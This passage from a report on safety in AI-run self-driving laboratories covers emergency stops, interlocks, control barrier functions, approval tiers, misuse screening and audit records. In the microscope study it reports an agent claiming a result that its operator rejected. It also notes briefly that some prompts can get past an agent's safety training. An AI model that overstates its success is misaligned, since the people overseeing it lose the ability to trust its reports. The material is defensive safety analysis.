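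For that reactor, a better emergency stop would turn off the pump and heater, halt the robotic arm, and keep the stirrer and cooler running. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to follow a planned shutdown sequence and keep some auxiliary equipment on. The standard also requires that the stop create no additional hazards and that nobody should have to consider its effects before pressing it. The laboratory's designers therefore have to work out in advance which equipment should keep running.

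After someone presses the emergency stop button, the system still has to reach a safe state, in which people can leave the equipment and materials without further harm. Sensors should confirm that the temperature is falling and that gas isn't building up. Some mixtures are unsafe to leave partway through a step, so the safest response may be to finish the step or add something that ends the reaction.

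The laboratory must also be able to reach a safe state when nobody has pressed an emergency stop. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers failures of the power supply or communication network separately from emergency stops. A power cut could turn off the cooler, which would need a backup supply. A network failure could cut off both a remote researcher's readings and their controls, so the equipment must be able to shut down safely by itself.

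Backup power doesn't help with every cooling failure. The CSB suggested that a blocked water pipe or a failed valve might have caused the one at T2.

### Interlocks

An interlock blocks an unsafe action no matter who or what commands it, without waiting for a person to notice a problem. For example, an interlock might keep a furnace from heating while its door is open. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, describes a "protective stop" that devices can trigger when they detect a person, whereas somebody has to press the robot's emergency stop.

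Interlocks are therefore the better protection against a collision that takes 0.2 seconds, if a sensor detects the obstacle early enough for the arm to brake. The Lightfall control platform likewise relied on interlocks rather than approval prompts to prevent injury.

An interlock can fail along with the system it protects. If a reactor's thermometer slips out of the liquid and reads 25 °C, the controller will keep heating. An interlock that uses the same thermometer will get the same reading and allow it. An interlock with its own thermometer and its own connection to the heater's power would prevent this.

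People can also remove a barrier without thinking of it as one. Sisson reports that the A-Lab team once attached a fake finger to a machine so that the lab's robots could start it. There is no suggestion that this was unsafe. But a start button that only a person can press works as an approval gate, even if its designer didn't intend it to, and a fake finger removes that gate.

Agents also need accurate information about equipment limits. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* announces a shared specification for agents that operate devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* says the specification records how a device works and how an AI may safely use it, including limits on an arm's speed and angles. Such a limit acts as an interlock only if something enforces it on every command.

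According to the same article, the EU machinery regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. A laboratory that wants an AI model to decide when to stop a robot may then face requirements that don't apply to an ordinary research agent.

### Control barrier functions

An interlock usually allows or refuses a command, but a control barrier function can reduce a heater's power or slow a robotic arm before the equipment reaches a limit. *Safe-SDL* recommends control barrier functions for keeping equipment within its operational design domain.

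The designer describes safety with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the laboratory. The function must stay at or above zero. For a temperature ceiling of 80 °C, *h*(*x*) = 80 − *T*, so it is 10 at 70 °C, zero at the ceiling and negative above it. (This is the earlier constraint *c*(*x*) = *T* − 80 with the sign reversed.)

The controller also needs a model of how the state changes:

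ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change and *u* is the command, such as the power sent to a heater. The term *f*(*x*) describes what would happen without a command, and *g*(*x*) describes how strongly the command affects the state.

From this model, the controller predicts how fast *h* will change. It accepts only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. A simple choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin can then shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

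If the agent requests a command *u*ₐ, the controller applies the permitted command *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*ₐ‖². This leaves a safe request unchanged and gives an unsafe one the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If there are several limits, *u* must satisfy the condition for each.

For example, 1 kilogram of mixture might need 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree and lose a steady 50 watts to the room. Each watt of heating above 50 then raises its temperature by 0.03 degrees a minute. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − *T*) degrees a minute.

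| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise | Highest permitted heater power |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1 degree a minute | 83 watts |
| 79 °C | 0.1 degrees a minute | 53 watts |
| 80 °C | None | 50 watts |

If the agent requests 200 watts at 70 °C, the controller supplies 83. If the agent requests 60 watts, it gets 60.

The mathematics guarantees that a system that starts in the safe region stays there, but only under demanding assumptions, one of which is that the model is accurate. If the model leaves out a reaction that releases 100 watts, the mixture can keep warming at 80 °C even with the heater off. The room removes only 50 watts at that temperature, so the mixture warms by 1.5 degrees a minute.

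Correcting the model wouldn't be enough, because a heater can't cool the mixture. The method requires that, from every permitted state, some available command can keep the system safe, so this reactor needs a cooler that is strong and fast enough. The sensors must also be accurate. If the thermometer reads five degrees too low, the controller will let the mixture reach 85 °C.

The guarantee also assumes that the controller continuously observes and adjusts the equipment. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that laboratories usually send separate commands that run for a set time. If the controller approved 83 watts at 70 °C and didn't check again for 15 minutes, the mixture would reach 85 °C even with a perfect model and thermometer.

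Because of these requirements, control barrier functions are much more suitable for a well-understood heater or robotic arm than for an unfamiliar reaction. They are also a poor fit for decisions with no useful intermediate option. A controller can send a heater 83 watts instead of 200, but adding slightly less acid to bleach may still release toxic gas.

The small corrections can also affect the science. If the record shows the requested 200 watts instead of the 83 watts the heater supplied, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from the result. A person who approved the original protocol should also be able to see that the equipment departed from it.

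### An agent at the microscope

All these protections depend on knowing the state of the equipment, which can be difficult even when no chemical reaction is involved. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave an agent control of a microscope that can image individual atoms by moving a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measuring a tiny electric current.

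Before taking measurements, an operator often has to reshape the tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Nobody can see the atoms at the end of the tip directly, so the operator judges its shape from the images it produces. The work can take hours.

A person first taught the agent the task. At first the agent had to ask permission before each action, but the team later let it operate more freely. Even in its "graduation" run, it needed two messages from the operator. The software still blocked commands that changed the instrument unless an operator had enabled them, and for safety it never let the agent control the voltage that drives the tip's positioning motor.

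The team then deliberately damaged the tip and gave the agent only a starting prompt. The agent took 70.8 minutes to produce a tip that could resolve atoms. When one image showed a bump rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew the tip without waiting for help. A different AI model, working with another tip and information that a positioning motor was jammed, succeeded in 116 minutes. A human expert checked both results.

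A smaller model received the same prompt as the second agent, including the warning about the jam, but failed. Telling an agent about a fault doesn't guarantee that it will respond well.

During the second successful run, the agent applied two identical 5-volt, one-millisecond pulses. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. A person asked to approve either pulse could not have predicted its effect. Checking the outcome was more useful, so the software sent the agent new measurements after every command that changed the instrument.

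But those measurements did not always reveal the cause of a problem. In another test, the operator bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent claimed to have resolved the atoms, but the operator rejected the claim. Later, the agent noticed strange current spikes but attributed them to a second point on the end of the tip. It stopped after trying everything it could. The operator then took over and couldn't fully resolve the atoms either, so the available evidence may not have been enough to identify the bend.

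When the motor first jammed, the agent also failed to recognise the fault. It guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and commanded longer movements, which could be dangerous if a stronger machine jammed. The operator told the agent about the fault and raised the motor's voltage, but the next 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres in the intended direction. The agent eventually prepared a usable tip.

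In another run, the agent had not found a clean area after 222 minutes and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by hand, which the agent could not do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes. Cheng and colleagues suspect the tip may already have been nearly good enough.

These are impressive results on a difficult instrument, but they come from a handful of runs. The team did not test the agent without the early approval gate, so the study can't show how many mistakes the gate prevented. The results still give good reasons to keep an independent check on an agent's claims of success and to let agents stop and ask for help.

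### What monitoring and stops can replace

Monitoring could reasonably replace approval of each pulse at the microscope. A bad pulse usually wasted some time and blunted the tip, but the damage was visible in the next image and another pulse could sometimes repair it. The same applies to many calibrations and measurements of finished samples, where the worst outcome is a wasted run. In all these cases, a working stop and someone who can respond by morning may be enough.

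Emergency stops don't protect against a collision that happens faster than a person can react. Interlocks can prevent some of those collisions if the sensors are good enough. Monitoring can't catch a fault that produces no signal, such as contamination in a sample that looks normal. Blank samples can reveal the contamination, but perhaps only after several experiments have gone wrong.

Some mistakes can't be undone, even if monitoring detects them immediately. An alarm won't bring back the only sample of a rare material once a robot has used it up, and a stop button won't separate two liquids that are already producing toxic gas. The laboratory has to prevent such mistakes before the robot moves, through a constraint, an interlock or an approval gate.

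A laboratory that wants to replace a gate with monitoring should first measure how long its response takes. Staff could fill the reactor with warm water, turn off the cooler at 3 a.m. without telling the researcher on call, and record how long someone takes to respond correctly. They could then compare that time with how long the real reaction would stay controllable without cooling.

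## Prior approval for hazardous or misusable experiments

The reason to require human approval for a dangerous experiment is the harm it could do, however well the equipment works. A laboratory with accurate sensors, tested interlocks and a clean safety record is still the wrong place to grow a virus that it can't contain.

Laboratories run by people already have such gates. Most of the rules behind them assume that a person writes a procedure, gets it approved and then follows it. In a self-driving laboratory, software may change the procedure hundreds of times after approval.

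### What existing rules require

The main US rule for chemistry laboratories is *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, a standard from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It requires employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to write a Chemical Hygiene Plan, which must state when an operation needs "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee".

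The standard doesn't list those operations, so each employer decides. The trade magazine Lab Manager gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. The standard's definition of a hazardous chemical covers harm to health and suffocation but not explosions, so an employer who relied only on that definition could miss such work. According to OSHA's *Laboratory Safety Guidance*, employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, even where no specific standard applies.

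Some of the standard's other requirements become harder to meet when software chooses the experiments. If a reaction produces a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume it is hazardous. A chemist may encounter such by-products occasionally, but a laboratory whose software explores unfamiliar reactions could produce several a night. The employer must also review the plan at least once a year, and a laboratory that runs 24 reactions a night would complete 8,760 in that time.

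The standard exempts work that gives employees no possible exposure to the chemicals, and its examples are test strips and pregnancy kits. A company with robots in a sealed cabinet would find it difficult to justify the exemption as long as people refill bottles, empty waste and repair the robots.

The latest amendment listed in the standard is from 2012. The Federal Register (2013) records a later revision to the standard's optional advice on writing plans, based on recommendations published in 2011. The rule is broad enough to cover experiments that an agent chooses, but neither the standard nor the advice was written with agents in mind.

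In biology, approval often comes from an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews proposed work with recombinant DNA and other biological hazards. The US National Institutes of Health's guidelines have long required the committee's approval before some experiments start, while for lower-risk ones researchers only have to notify the committee as they begin. Only the approval requirement is a gate by the do-nothing test, because the lower-risk experiments can start without any action from the committee.

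US Army rules for biological defence laboratories (*32 C.F.R. Subpart C—Operational Requirements*) required staff to check that the written policies described the intended work before starting a new procedure. A departure from the facility requirements needed approval from the safety officer and the commander or institute director, and also from the biosafety committee if it involved recombinant DNA.

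### What one approval covers

Suppose a safety officer approves a heat-releasing reaction in a 1-millilitre vial, and software then runs 300 variations of it. If the approval covers only the exact procedure, the officer has to make another 300 decisions. An approval that also covers "minor changes" needs a definition of which changes count as minor.

Small changes can add up under a percentage limit, as with Lightfall's motor moves. If the software may raise a concentration by up to 5% from one run to the next, 20 increases can multiply it by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. The software should therefore compare each variation with the approved procedure, not with the previous run.

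The same percentage can also be harmless for one setting and dangerous for another, such as volume. A reaction releases heat throughout the liquid but loses it through the surface. For containers of the same shape, surface area grows with volume *V* as *V*^(2/3), so the cooling surface per millilitre shrinks as *V*^(−1/3). Compared with a 1-millilitre reaction, each millilitre has half the cooling surface at 8 millilitres and a tenth at 1 litre. A reaction that stays cool in a vial may overheat in a flask, so the officer might allow a wide range of reaction times but a narrow range of volumes.

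OSHA requires employers to train workers before giving them assignments with "new exposure situations", which suggests another limit on what software should change without approval. If it switches solvents overnight, the technician who empties the waste in the morning may handle a chemical that nobody has warned them about. A variation that exposes people to something new should therefore wait for approval, even if the robot can handle it safely.

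Hazards can also build up over many individually harmless variations. *SciTrace* (2026) describes safety checks for AI research agents that pass a running record of risks from one stage of a project to the next. When a language model checks an experiment plan, it also receives any warnings from the planning stage and is instructed to scrutinize the plan more closely if there are any.

Ordinary software with a fixed cap would limit a running total, such as the amount of an unstable by-product in the waste bottle, more dependably than a language model instructed to be careful.

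### Sorting experiments by hazard

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong et al., 2024) compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies. It argues that safety must become a priority as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry, with possible accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures.

That range is a good argument against a single approval rule. It also weakens the comparison with cars, because changing a laboratory's reagents can change the worst possible outcome, while a car on an unfamiliar road can still crash in much the same ways as before.

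A laboratory can instead sort experiments into tiers, with stricter approval for more dangerous work. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents for chemistry, says the risk depends on the agent's authority, whether its actions are reversible, which substances and equipment it can affect, and the consequences of a mistake. The most useful considerations for deciding whether an experiment needs prior approval are how severe the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, whether it could spread outside the laboratory, and how novel the experiment is.

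Chemical labels are a convenient starting point for rating severity. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for molecules designed by AI, sorts 68 standard hazard statements into five levels. The top level includes substances that can kill people and substances that are extremely flammable or explosive. Level 2 includes milder irritants and combustible substances.

However, these levels describe individual substances, and the hazard of an experiment also depends on the amount, the temperature and what else is in the container. The earlier mixture of bleach and acid was dangerous because the two reacted to produce a toxic gas.

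Reversibility matters because monitoring can help when someone can still correct a mistake. But it means little without considering severity. For example, a robot can't recover a drop of water that has evaporated, but such a minor loss doesn't require prior approval.

An experiment's novelty matters when it leaves chemists unable to rule out a severe result. They should therefore judge a new reaction by the worst outcome they consider credible, not the one they expect. Novelty alone doesn't make an experiment harmful. A new mixture of food dyes, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone.

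Experiments that could cause harm outside the laboratory deserve the strictest controls, because the people affected haven't agreed to the risk and can't stop the experiment. If an organism can spread, shutting down the equipment may not end the danger.

It is better to choose a tier by asking first whether the laboratory can contain the worst credible outcome, then whether that outcome could seriously hurt someone or destroy something irreplaceable, and finally whether tested limits would prevent it. Adding up scores for the four considerations would be a poor method, because an experiment that was mild, reversible and familiar could earn a low total despite being able to harm a whole neighbourhood. Five invented experiments show how these questions could work in practice.

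| Experiment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring finished dye samples again | Automatic | The worst likely result is a wasted sample, and there is more of it |
| Tuning a familiar reaction in 1-millilitre vials | Campaign approval | A vial could burst, but known limits on temperature, volume and ingredients prevent this |
| Mixing two reactive substances for the first time | Individual approval | Nobody knows which limits would be enough |
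| Running the familiar reaction in a 1-litre flask | Individual approval | The flask cools less effectively, and a runaway reaction could injure someone |
| Growing a virus that infects people in a laboratory equipped only for harmless cells | Not permitted | An escape could harm people outside, and the laboratory can't contain the virus |

When reviewing an individual experiment, the approver can set conditions instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. For the two reactive substances, they could ask for a much smaller test behind a shield. For the 1-litre reaction, they could require measurements of how much heat it releases.

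The last experiment might be acceptable in another laboratory with the right containment and review. In this one, approvers should not be able to allow it with a click, because their approval wouldn't make the room any safer.

An experiment that fits none of the tiers should require individual approval. Otherwise, a hazard that was left out of the tiers by mistake would be permitted by default, as happens when a campaign is missing a constraint.

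### Whether AI can assess the hazards

Someone has to assign each experiment to a tier, and a laboratory that runs hundreds of variations a week may want to use an AI model for this. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models understand laboratory safety.

The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, the models had to identify hazards in one test and predict consequences in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 87% correct. Identifying hazards without a list of options was much harder, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 68%. The models were better at predicting consequences, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 86%.

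If a model had a 68% chance of finding each hazard, independently of the others, it would find all three hazards in an experiment only about 31% of the time. The models in the benchmark averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on problems caused by improper operation, so they would probably miss those problems more often.

GPT-4o-mini got the top score partly because it listed more hazards than other models, which gave it more chances to match the experts' answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did better. Long lists may raise a benchmark score, but a reviewer may start to ignore them.

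On one question, GPT-4o wrongly chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride as the pair of chemicals most likely to be more toxic together than separately, on the grounds that both damage the liver. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. A model that reasons this way could put the wrong pairs in a table of combinations forbidden during a campaign.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about the best models in late 2026. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can assign an experiment to the right approval tier. Surprisingly, letting models look up reference material often made their results worse, and ChemCrow, an agent with specialised chemistry tools, gave inconsistent gains.

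In a June 2026 preprint, Kang, Leong and colleagues presented El Agente Seguro, a newer agent built specifically for chemical safety. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* suggests using it for the hazard assessment that the Toronto chromatography system lacks. The agent would advise, and the researcher who approves the campaign's limits would still decide. The Toronto team has not yet tested the two systems together.

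Other safety agents block or allow requests without human approval. Nanowerk (2025) describes one, SciGuard, which checks chemistry requests against guidelines, safety databases and regulations. It would block a request to make a banned compound, for example, but answer a question about how to handle a common solvent. Because SciGuard controls only an AI model's answers, a laboratory using it would still need a check on the commands that reach the robot.

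A sensible compromise is to let an AI model move an experiment to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. If the model misses a hazard, the original tier still applies, and if it raises a false alarm, the laboratory loses some time. This works only if people set the original tiers carefully, because the model may not notice that a tier is too loose.

### Misuse and remote customers

The tiers above mainly deal with accidents, but someone might also want to cause harm. A stricter temperature limit does not stop someone from producing a poison that can be made within that limit.

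Lack of skill has prevented some misuse, and self-driving laboratories could weaken that barrier. AutoDNA's builders, for instance, want it to serve non-specialists. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could begin to use specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. This doesn't show that agents can complete a harmful project. Lee and colleagues recommend next testing agents' ability to design things.

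Misuse is harder to spot at a laboratory that takes orders remotely. In a university department, colleagues usually know what a chemist works on and may notice an odd request. Staff at a remote laboratory may know only a customer's email address and payment card. The customer's software may also choose the experiments, as in the 2021 enzyme project where a company's control system sent instructions to robots in a government laboratory.

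The laboratory can screen customers by checking their identity, their employer and whether the request fits their work. It can screen orders by checking the requested materials and products against lists of dangerous ones. It needs both because a well-known university can have a malicious employee, and an ordinary-looking order may come from someone using a false name.

Early safety tools for chemistry agents focused on the user's request. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes a tool in ChemCrow that screens requests so that the agent doesn't make a hazardous chemical in response to a malicious command. A check like this is weaker if it depends on the user's explanation, because people can lie about their purpose. *Molecular LLM Agents* also warns that some prompts can get around an agent's safety training. Checking the chemical to be made against a database is more dependable because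 the result doesn't depend on what the user claims.

If software will change an order between rounds of experiments, the laboratory should screen the proposed products before every round, not just when the order arrives. A customer might order 50 variations of a harmless molecule, and the software could reach a toxic one in round six. The laboratory should also keep a record across each customer's orders, since a hazardous project can look harmless when its parts are ordered separately.

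OSHA's laboratory standard does little to prevent misuse because its purpose is to protect employees. A laboratory that makes a chemical for an outside user must follow separate rules on labels and safety data sheets, which warn the customer about the hazards. But the laboratory doesn't have to ask how the customer plans to use the chemical.

A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and an executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. But a rule about buying DNA doesn't necessarily cover a remote experiment that uses materials the laboratory already has. A laboratory that waits for a rule specific to its business may screen very little.

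Most requests that screening flags will be legitimate. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, one of them malicious, and its software flags 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Staff would have about 200 flagged requests to investigate, at most one of them malicious. They should look for new information rather than simply reread each request, for example by calling the customer's institution on a number the customer didn't supply.

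### Why the approver may need to be someone else

An experimenter who intends harm will approve their own experiment. Even an honest one wants the result and, when reviewing the experiment, may overlook the same hazard they missed while planning it. OSHA's standard lets the employer choose the approver and doesn't require that person to be independent of the experiment.

*Feasibility Study for BioLEIR* (2018) describes a proposed biomedical facility at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Visiting scientists would submit each experiment to a technical board, along with a safety file. The board would assess the risks and either approve the experiment or ask for more safety measures. Visitors would also write procedures for any hazards they brought, such as chemicals. The study ruled out viruses and other biological hazards, so the board wouldn't have to judge them case by case.

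An outside board has a weakness too, because it may know less than the experimenter about the chemistry. At a remote laboratory, the customer may understand the reaction while the staff know the ventilation and the robots. The customer should therefore supply the safety information, and someone at the laboratory should decide. That person shouldn't be the salesperson who earns a commission on the order. (Who is legally responsible if the approver gets it wrong is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

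The control system can enforce this separation for experiments in the individual tier by refusing an authorization token from the account that submitted the request. It should also refuse one from an agent acting for the experimenter, who could otherwise use the agent as a second approver.

Low-risk work doesn't need such an independent approver. A chemist who wants to remeasure a dye sample gains little from a colleague's signature. The case for a separate approver is much stronger when the experiment could hurt people other than the experimenter, because those people have no say in whether it runs.

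### The cost of broad gates

Critics can reasonably object that prior approval slows harmless work and favours large institutions. If a committee meets every four weeks, a request that arrives at a random time waits two weeks on average. A project that needs separate approval for each of ten successive changes would spend about 20 weeks waiting.

The same approval rule may burden a start-up or small college more than a large university. The university may have a full-time safety officer who can answer the same day, while the smaller organization may have to pay a consultant or wait for a volunteer.

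Tiers answer much of this objection. If only one of the ten changes needs the committee, the average wait falls from 20 weeks to two. A simple calculation can help decide which change that should be. Let *p* be the chance that an experiment would cause serious harm, *q* the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem, *L* the cost of the harm and *r* the cost of the review, including any delay. The review is worth its cost when:

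p × q × L > r

If one experiment in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer catches half of the dangerous ones, and each review costs $50, then reviewing every experiment is worthwhile only if a dangerous one would cause more than $100,000 of harm on average. A wasted dye sample costs far less than that, but an explosion could easily cost more.

The numbers will often be guesses, especially for new reactions. The formula is also a poor guide when the harm would fall on people outside the laboratory, since the laboratory could save money by accepting a risk its neighbours would refuse. The strictest tiers should therefore not depend on this calculation alone.

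Large institutions keep some of their advantage even with tiers, because someone has to write and update the tiers. A small laboratory may choose very broad tiers because it lacks the staff to write better ones. Small laboratories could share a set of tiers for common reactions, or an approver for the few experiments that need one, but they would still have to check that the shared rules suited their own equipment.

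Researchers may also redesign experiments to stay in a lower tier, which can make them safer. If the limit is 100 millilitres, a chemist might replace a 1-litre reaction with ten 100-millilitre batches, run one after another. The smaller batches cool better, so they are less likely to overheat. But running all ten at once under the same fume hood could release as much gas as the original reaction, so the limit should also cover the total volume in use at any time.

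## Who is accountable for an approved experiment

If an approved experiment injures someone, the approver is easy to blame because their name is in the record. But the record shows only that they agreed to the experiment, and they may have had no realistic way to foresee or stop the accident.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. the chemist in the overnight campaign approves a list of solvents and a ceiling of 80 °C. At 2 a.m. the agent heats diethyl ether to 80 °C in a sealed vial, which bursts and cuts a technician. The agent's choice helped cause the injury, and so did the approved limits, which allowed that solvent at that temperature. A purchasing manager who had switched to thinner vials also contributed.

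A slightly different group of people had the authority to prevent the injury. The chemist could have refused the limits, and a safety officer could have insisted on a lower ceiling for ether, but the purchasing manager had no say in the experiment.

A further question is who must explain the injury, pay for it or face discipline. In the US, the federal standard for chemistry laboratories places its duties on the employer, regardless of who approved the experiment. The agent can't be held accountable because it has no money or job to lose.

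### The case for a named approver

A self-driving laboratory may depend on an AI company, a robot manufacturer, a software team and several scientists, and after an accident each can blame the others. If one person has signed for the experiment, an injured technician knows whom to ask and investigators know where to start.

A signature may also make the approver more careful, although the survey of developers who use coding agents gives some reason to doubt it.

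### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that responsibility often falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

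One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. A chemist who approves the next step because the screen shows "heater off" could make the same mistake if the heater did not respond to the command.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how unevenly blame can be divided between a company and the person supervising its automated system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver, who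 had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch for a rare failure.

Given Elish's objection, laboratories should still name approvers but give those people enough control to deserve the responsibility.

### Conditions for a fair approval

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excuses people for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance is their own fault. The same reasoning gives four conditions for blaming an approver who failed to prevent an accident.

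The approver needs information that would reveal the danger, such as the solvent and the type of vial as well as the temperature. They need to know enough to recognise it, because a biologist may see "diethyl ether, 80 °C" and not know that ether boils well below that temperature. They need time to think before the decision is due. Finally, they need the power to refuse, which they lack if the agent can get the same result through another tool or if a manager punishes anyone who delays a run.

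If any one of these is missing, the approver probably couldn't have prevented the accident, and blaming them won't prevent the next one. But an approver is responsible if they sign knowing that information is missing, or if they are a biologist who falsely claims to understand the chemistry.

If a laboratory head sets up an approval gate that no one could operate carefully, the head should be held responsible instead of the approver. This gives the people who design gates a good reason to make them workable.

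### An evening approval and forty prompts

The chemist who approved the limits at 6 p.m. had the reagent list and as much time as she wanted to review it. If she knew the chemistry and could have refused approval, she should be accountable for a foreseeable gap in the limits, such as allowing bleach and hydrochloric acid in the same vial. The safety officer who reviewed the same list should share that responsibility.

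She shouldn't answer for a needle that became blocked at midnight, unless she ignored an earlier warning about it. She also shouldn't answer for a limit that someone raised after she went home. The thinner vials are a harder case. If the approval screen named the old vials, she had the wrong information, but if it didn't mention vials at all, she arguably should have asked.

Suppose instead that a researcher approves 40 separate actions in an afternoon, and one causes the same accident. At about eight seconds each, as in Yan's experiment, he spends just over five minutes on all 40. Each prompt shows one command, so the solvent may appear in prompt 12 and the temperature in prompt 33. He could have clicked "no" at any point, but he had poor information and very little time.

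Accident investigators sometimes apply a "substitution test" by considering whether another person with similar training would probably have done the same thing. When Anthropic tested people, they rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If 19 out of 20 people would have missed the danger, disciplining this researcher would do little to protect the technician, so the laboratory should change the prompts.

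The answer is different if the approver noticed the ether and approved the heating anyway, or if he had turned off a more informative review to save time. The list of forty approvals would look the same in each case, so an investigator needs more than that list to judge him fairly.

### What the record must contain

An investigator has to reconstruct what the approver saw and what the equipment did afterwards. For the burst vial, the investigator would need to be able to answer at least these questions from the record.

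| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| What did the chemist approve? | The exact version of the protocol or limits, with a checksum, and the screen she saw |
| Who approved it? | The account of the person who clicked, and their authority to approve |
| When? | The time of the approval, on a clock that matches the instruments' clocks |
| What could the software do? | The limits in force for each command, including the equipment they assumed |
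| What changed later? | The old and new values, who changed them and whether anyone approved the change |
| What happened? | Each command, the equipment's response, the sensor readings, and any refusal or override |

According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the Toronto chromatography system stored its agent's tool calls in order with their arguments and results, along with conversations and versioned plans. The team could use these records to draw a timeline of the campaign, including when the researcher raised the injection limit outside the approval step.

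But the system attributes actions to the owner of the project "room", a workspace that several researchers can share. Recording who clicked would be better. The team also exported its trace before the agent tried to measure a failed well again and was refused, so the trace doesn't include that refusal. The team lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work.

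### The October 2026 proposal

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete record in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*. Several of them also worked on *Safe-SDL*, and they build on its idea of checking each action before it runs.

Their system would create a separate event when the AI proposes an action, when the safety check accepts or blocks it, when the software sends it, and when the device acknowledges and completes it. Any corrective action would also get its own event. Each event would list the earlier events that led to it, so an investigator could start at the burst vial and work back through the heating command and the safety check to the agent's original proposal.

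This would help separate the possible causes. If a heater reached 80 °C when the AI's command was for 60 °C, investigators should examine the heater, but if the command was for 80 °C, the heater worked correctly. The proposal also distinguishes a command that a device has accepted from one that it has completed, the difference the operators missed at Three Mile Island.

Clock errors can make an approval appear to come after the reaction started. If the approval server runs three minutes fast, a chemist's approval at 5:59 p.m. would be recorded as 6:02, after a reaction that began at 6:01. Zhang and colleagues would therefore record the device's time, the controlling software's time and any known difference between them. They would also stop the software from sending an action until it had saved the proposal and the result of the safety check, so the software couldn't start an unrecorded action.

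A laboratory could record all of the proposal's minimum fields and know that someone had overridden a safety check, but not who. The "identity" group identifies experiments and events, not people, and the group that includes operator overrides does not specify the operator's name. The fix is simple because the provenance standard that the proposal draws on can link an action to a person.

Much of the system is still a design. The team has built a control engine, connections to devices, and a database of commands and device events. It has not finished testing whether the records are enough to reconstruct a complete run. The linked events, synchronised clocks and hardware safety tests are still proposed or unfinished.

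The existing database normally adds entries without changing old ones, but a user with enough privileges could still alter them. A laboratory that might have to defend its records in court needs storage that reveals tampering. It should also keep a copy beyond the reach of the people whose decisions it records, including the laboratory head.

### Electronic signatures

Some laboratories already have to follow detailed US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for electronic approvals. These rules, 21 CFR Part 11, cover electronic records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency.

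Part 11 requires a signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another. Each signature must belong to one individual, so people can't sign through a shared laboratory account, and an agent can't sign as its user. For many systems, Part 11 also requires an automatic, time-stamped audit trail that preserves earlier entries when someone changes them.

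Stating what a signature means is especially useful at an approval gate, because "approved" could mean that the chemist checked the hazards or only that she agreed to spend the money. If the screen shows which, she has less reason to worry about taking responsibility for something she never reviewed.

But Part 11 doesn't guarantee careful reading. A person who signs with a user name and password must enter both the first time, but needs only one of them for later signatures in the same continuous session. The researcher with 40 prompts could type his password for each one, as required, and still miss the ether.

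Whether Part 11 applies depends on the purpose of the record, regardless of how automated the laboratory is. It can cover a robot that runs a required safety study for a new drug or tests a batch of medicine before release. It generally doesn't cover a university laboratory that is improving the yield of a dye. (The FDA has also said, in guidance from 2003, that it doesn't intend to enforce some of the audit-trail and validation requirements, although the underlying rules for each kind of record still apply.)

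### The EU AI Act

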